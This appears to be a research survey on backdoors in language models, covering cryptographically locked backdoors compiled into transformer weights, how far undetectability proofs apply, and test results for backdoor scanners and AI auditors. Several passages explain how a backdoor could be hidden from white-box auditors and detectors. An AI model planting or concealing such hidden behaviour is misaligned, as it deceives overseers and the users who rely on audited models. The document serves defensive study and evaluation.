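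In 2024 Draguns and colleagues built a backdoor into transformers that is protected by a cryptographic check. According to Eggen and colleagues, Draguns's team compiled cryptographic functions into transformer modules and wrote these into the weights. The backdoor is unelicitable, meaning that no efficient search can bring out the hidden behaviour without the key, even with white-box access.

Weights can contain a check without revealing what passes it. Suppose the model reads two whole numbers greater than 1 from the prompt, multiplies them and compares the product with 8,633, which is stored in the weights. Only 89 and 97 pass. An auditor who reads the weights can see what the check does, but still has to factor 8,633 to find the numbers that pass. That is easy for a number this small, but not for the product of two primes with many hundreds of digits each.

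A transformer can do this kind of check in steps. Attention layers copy the relevant parts of the prompt to one position. The feed-forward neurons there combine the bits with "and", "or" and "not", and each block passes its results to the next. The last step compares the result with the stored number and turns on the hidden behaviour if they match. A compiler translates these operations into weights, much as a software compiler translates a program into machine instructions.

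As with signatures, an efficient method for finding inputs that pass the check would break the cryptography behind it, here by reversing a one-way function.

But an auditor with white-box access can bypass the check. In the example, they could edit the model so that the final comparison always returns a match, then see what the model does. To prevent this, an attacker would have to encrypt the instructions for the hidden behaviour so that only the two secret numbers decrypt them. The auditor could also feed in activations that no real token produces. To guard against that, the circuit would first have to convert its inputs into clean bits.

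The auditor may also notice the circuit. Eggen and colleagues point out that Draguns and colleagues' construction is not fully white-box undetectable. A compiler sets the circuit's weights to carry out exact logic, so they probably look quite different from trained weights. For instance, many may be zero or repeat the same few values. Someone who finds the circuit can delete it without knowing the key. Unelicitability therefore hides the backdoor from an auditor who tests the model's behaviour, but may not hide it from one who inspects the weights.

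An attacker has to write such a check into the weights directly. By Kaneko's argument, poisoned labels could not install it.

### Which proofs of undetectability carry over?

Goldwasser and colleagues' signature backdoor carries over to language models if the auditor has only black-box access. A company that lets people use its model only through its own servers could check every prompt for a valid signature and send signed prompts to a second model, and the same proof would apply.

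The proofs that cover an auditor with white-box access each assume honest models of a particular kind.

| Construction | What an honest model must look like | Does an ordinary language model fit? | Could that change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues' cosine and ReLU networks | One hidden layer, whose random weights stay fixed | No, training changes every layer | Unknown, because the backdoor would have to survive training |
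| Bogdanov and colleagues' deep networks | A fixed random first layer, whole-number inputs, and later layers that roughly preserve distances | No | Unlikely for text |
| Choudhary and colleagues' edited image classifiers | Pretrained weights with added random noise, and ReLU neurons | Usually not | Possibly, if honest suppliers added such noise |
| Kalavasis and colleagues' obfuscated models | The honest supplier also obfuscates the model | No | Only if obfuscation becomes practical |

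The construction by Bogdanov and colleagues might seem suitable for text, because it requires discrete inputs and they mention text as an example. A language model's embedding layer also compresses its input, replacing a choice among about 50,000 tokens with a shorter list of numbers. Mathematically, it multiplies a matrix by a list that has a 1 in the chosen token's place and zeros everywhere else.

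But the attacker triggers this backdoor by adding a key of +1s and −1s to the input, and the result would no longer correspond to any token. At a single position, the attacker can only swap one token for another. A vocabulary of 50,000 has about 1.25 billion pairs of tokens, few enough for anyone to check. Even if the embeddings stayed random, the key would therefore give its holder no advantage at this layer. This obstacle seems inherent to text, though it would not apply to a model that receives images through a fixed random layer.

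The condition that the later layers preserve distances also fails. Before predicting a token, many language models scale the final list of numbers to a standard size, so a list and its double give the same prediction. Bogdanov and colleagues need this condition only to prove that the key gives its holder real power. The backdoor would stay hidden without it, because an honest and a backdoored model differ only in how the first layer's random numbers were drawn.

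The proof by Choudhary and colleagues comes closer to practice because it starts from pretrained networks. But it compares backdoored models with honest ones made by adding random noise to those networks' weights, and Eggen and colleagues object that trained weights don't naturally look like this. If the original model is public, an auditor can also subtract its weights from those of the suspect copy and examine the difference. The proof's reliance on ReLU may be easier to overcome, since other kinds of edit already work with smooth activation functions.

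Eggen and colleagues conjecture that an auditor without a clean copy cannot distinguish the image classifiers they edited from unedited ones, but they have not proved it. Their method could probably work on a language model's last layers, since it also worked on a transformer.

All the proofs that use random weights hide the backdoor in numbers whose distribution in an honest model has a simple formula, such as a bell curve. Nobody has such a formula for the weights of a trained language model. Without one, it is hard to state precisely what the attacker would have to imitate, let alone prove that the imitation succeeds. But an auditor who has no trusted copy also has only a rough idea of what a clean model looks like. Obfuscation avoids the problem by scrambling everything, which is why Kalavasis and colleagues could extend their proof to language models, though the attack is only theoretical.

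### What have scanners been tested on?

Most scanners for language models have been tested only on backdoors that someone trained in. Bullwinkel and colleagues, for example, tested their scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, all with backdoors from fine-tuning. The scanner looks for triggers in the text that a model has memorised. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the other signs it relies on. The trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output much less random, and incomplete versions of the trigger often work too.

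This scanner would probably struggle with the edits by Zeng and colleagues. An edited model has no poisoned examples to repeat, and because the edit comes after the last attention layer, it cannot change where the model's attention goes on a given text. The drop in randomness would remain, but the scanner would first have to find the trigger. The edits by Liu and colleagues show that a handcrafted trigger can be quite exact, so partial versions of it may not help.

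Other evaluations also leave out backdoors written directly into weights. The language-model tests in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) used models trained on poisoned examples, as did ToxScreen. *BackFlush* (2026) lists weight editing among the threats to language models but evaluates its defence on backdoors introduced by fine-tuning.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to find triggers from the weights without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect model's and scores each token by how strongly the changes in the early layers act on it. Clean fine-tuning also favours certain tokens, so Khilar compares each score with those from several clean fine-tuned models. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, the highest-ranked token was part of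 the trigger. When an attacker had trained the model to keep this score low, the method found neither of two triggers.

A search of the early layers would find nothing if only the model's last block had been edited. But subtracting the original model's weights would be enough to expose such an edit, because every other weight would be unchanged. Fine-tuning the whole model would make the edit less obvious. Khilar cites evidence that backdoors are harder to detect from the weights of larger models. One method for spotting poisoned add-ons had a perfect score on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but scored only 0.65 on models with 7 billion (guessing would score 0.5).

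Two groups have tested detectors on edited language models. Zeng and colleagues used 114 edited and 103 clean models and did not give the detectors an original for comparison. They first asked AI agents to inspect each model:

| Auditor | Edited models flagged | Edited models called clean | Clean models flagged | Clean models called clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 | 0 | 1 of 103 | 0 |
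| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 | 47 | 2 of 103 | 96 |

The auditors reached no decision in the remaining cases. GPT-6 Astra rarely flagged a clean model as backdoored, but it never classified any model as clean, so a user could not have relied on it to approve a download.

They also built a statistical detector that looks for signs of their edit, such as a neuron whose two sets of incoming weights point the same way and whose output weights strongly favour one token. It flagged 32 of 35 edited models and 3 of 31 clean ones. All the edited models were made from the same three originals with the same type of edit, and they had trained the detector on other models from that set. Its accuracy on a different type of edit could be much lower.

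Tanveer's scanner labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". But it also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious", so it could not clear any model for use.

An auditor with a trusted original is in a better position. Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing every copy with the model it claims to come from, because fine-tuning changes many weights a little, whereas their edits change a few neurons a lot. This rule of thumb would not catch every edit. In one session by Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek Flash edited 22.5 million weights in a single matrix, but the matrix's overall magnitude changed by only about half a percent. There is also no trusted original to compare against if the company that trained the model planted the backdoor.
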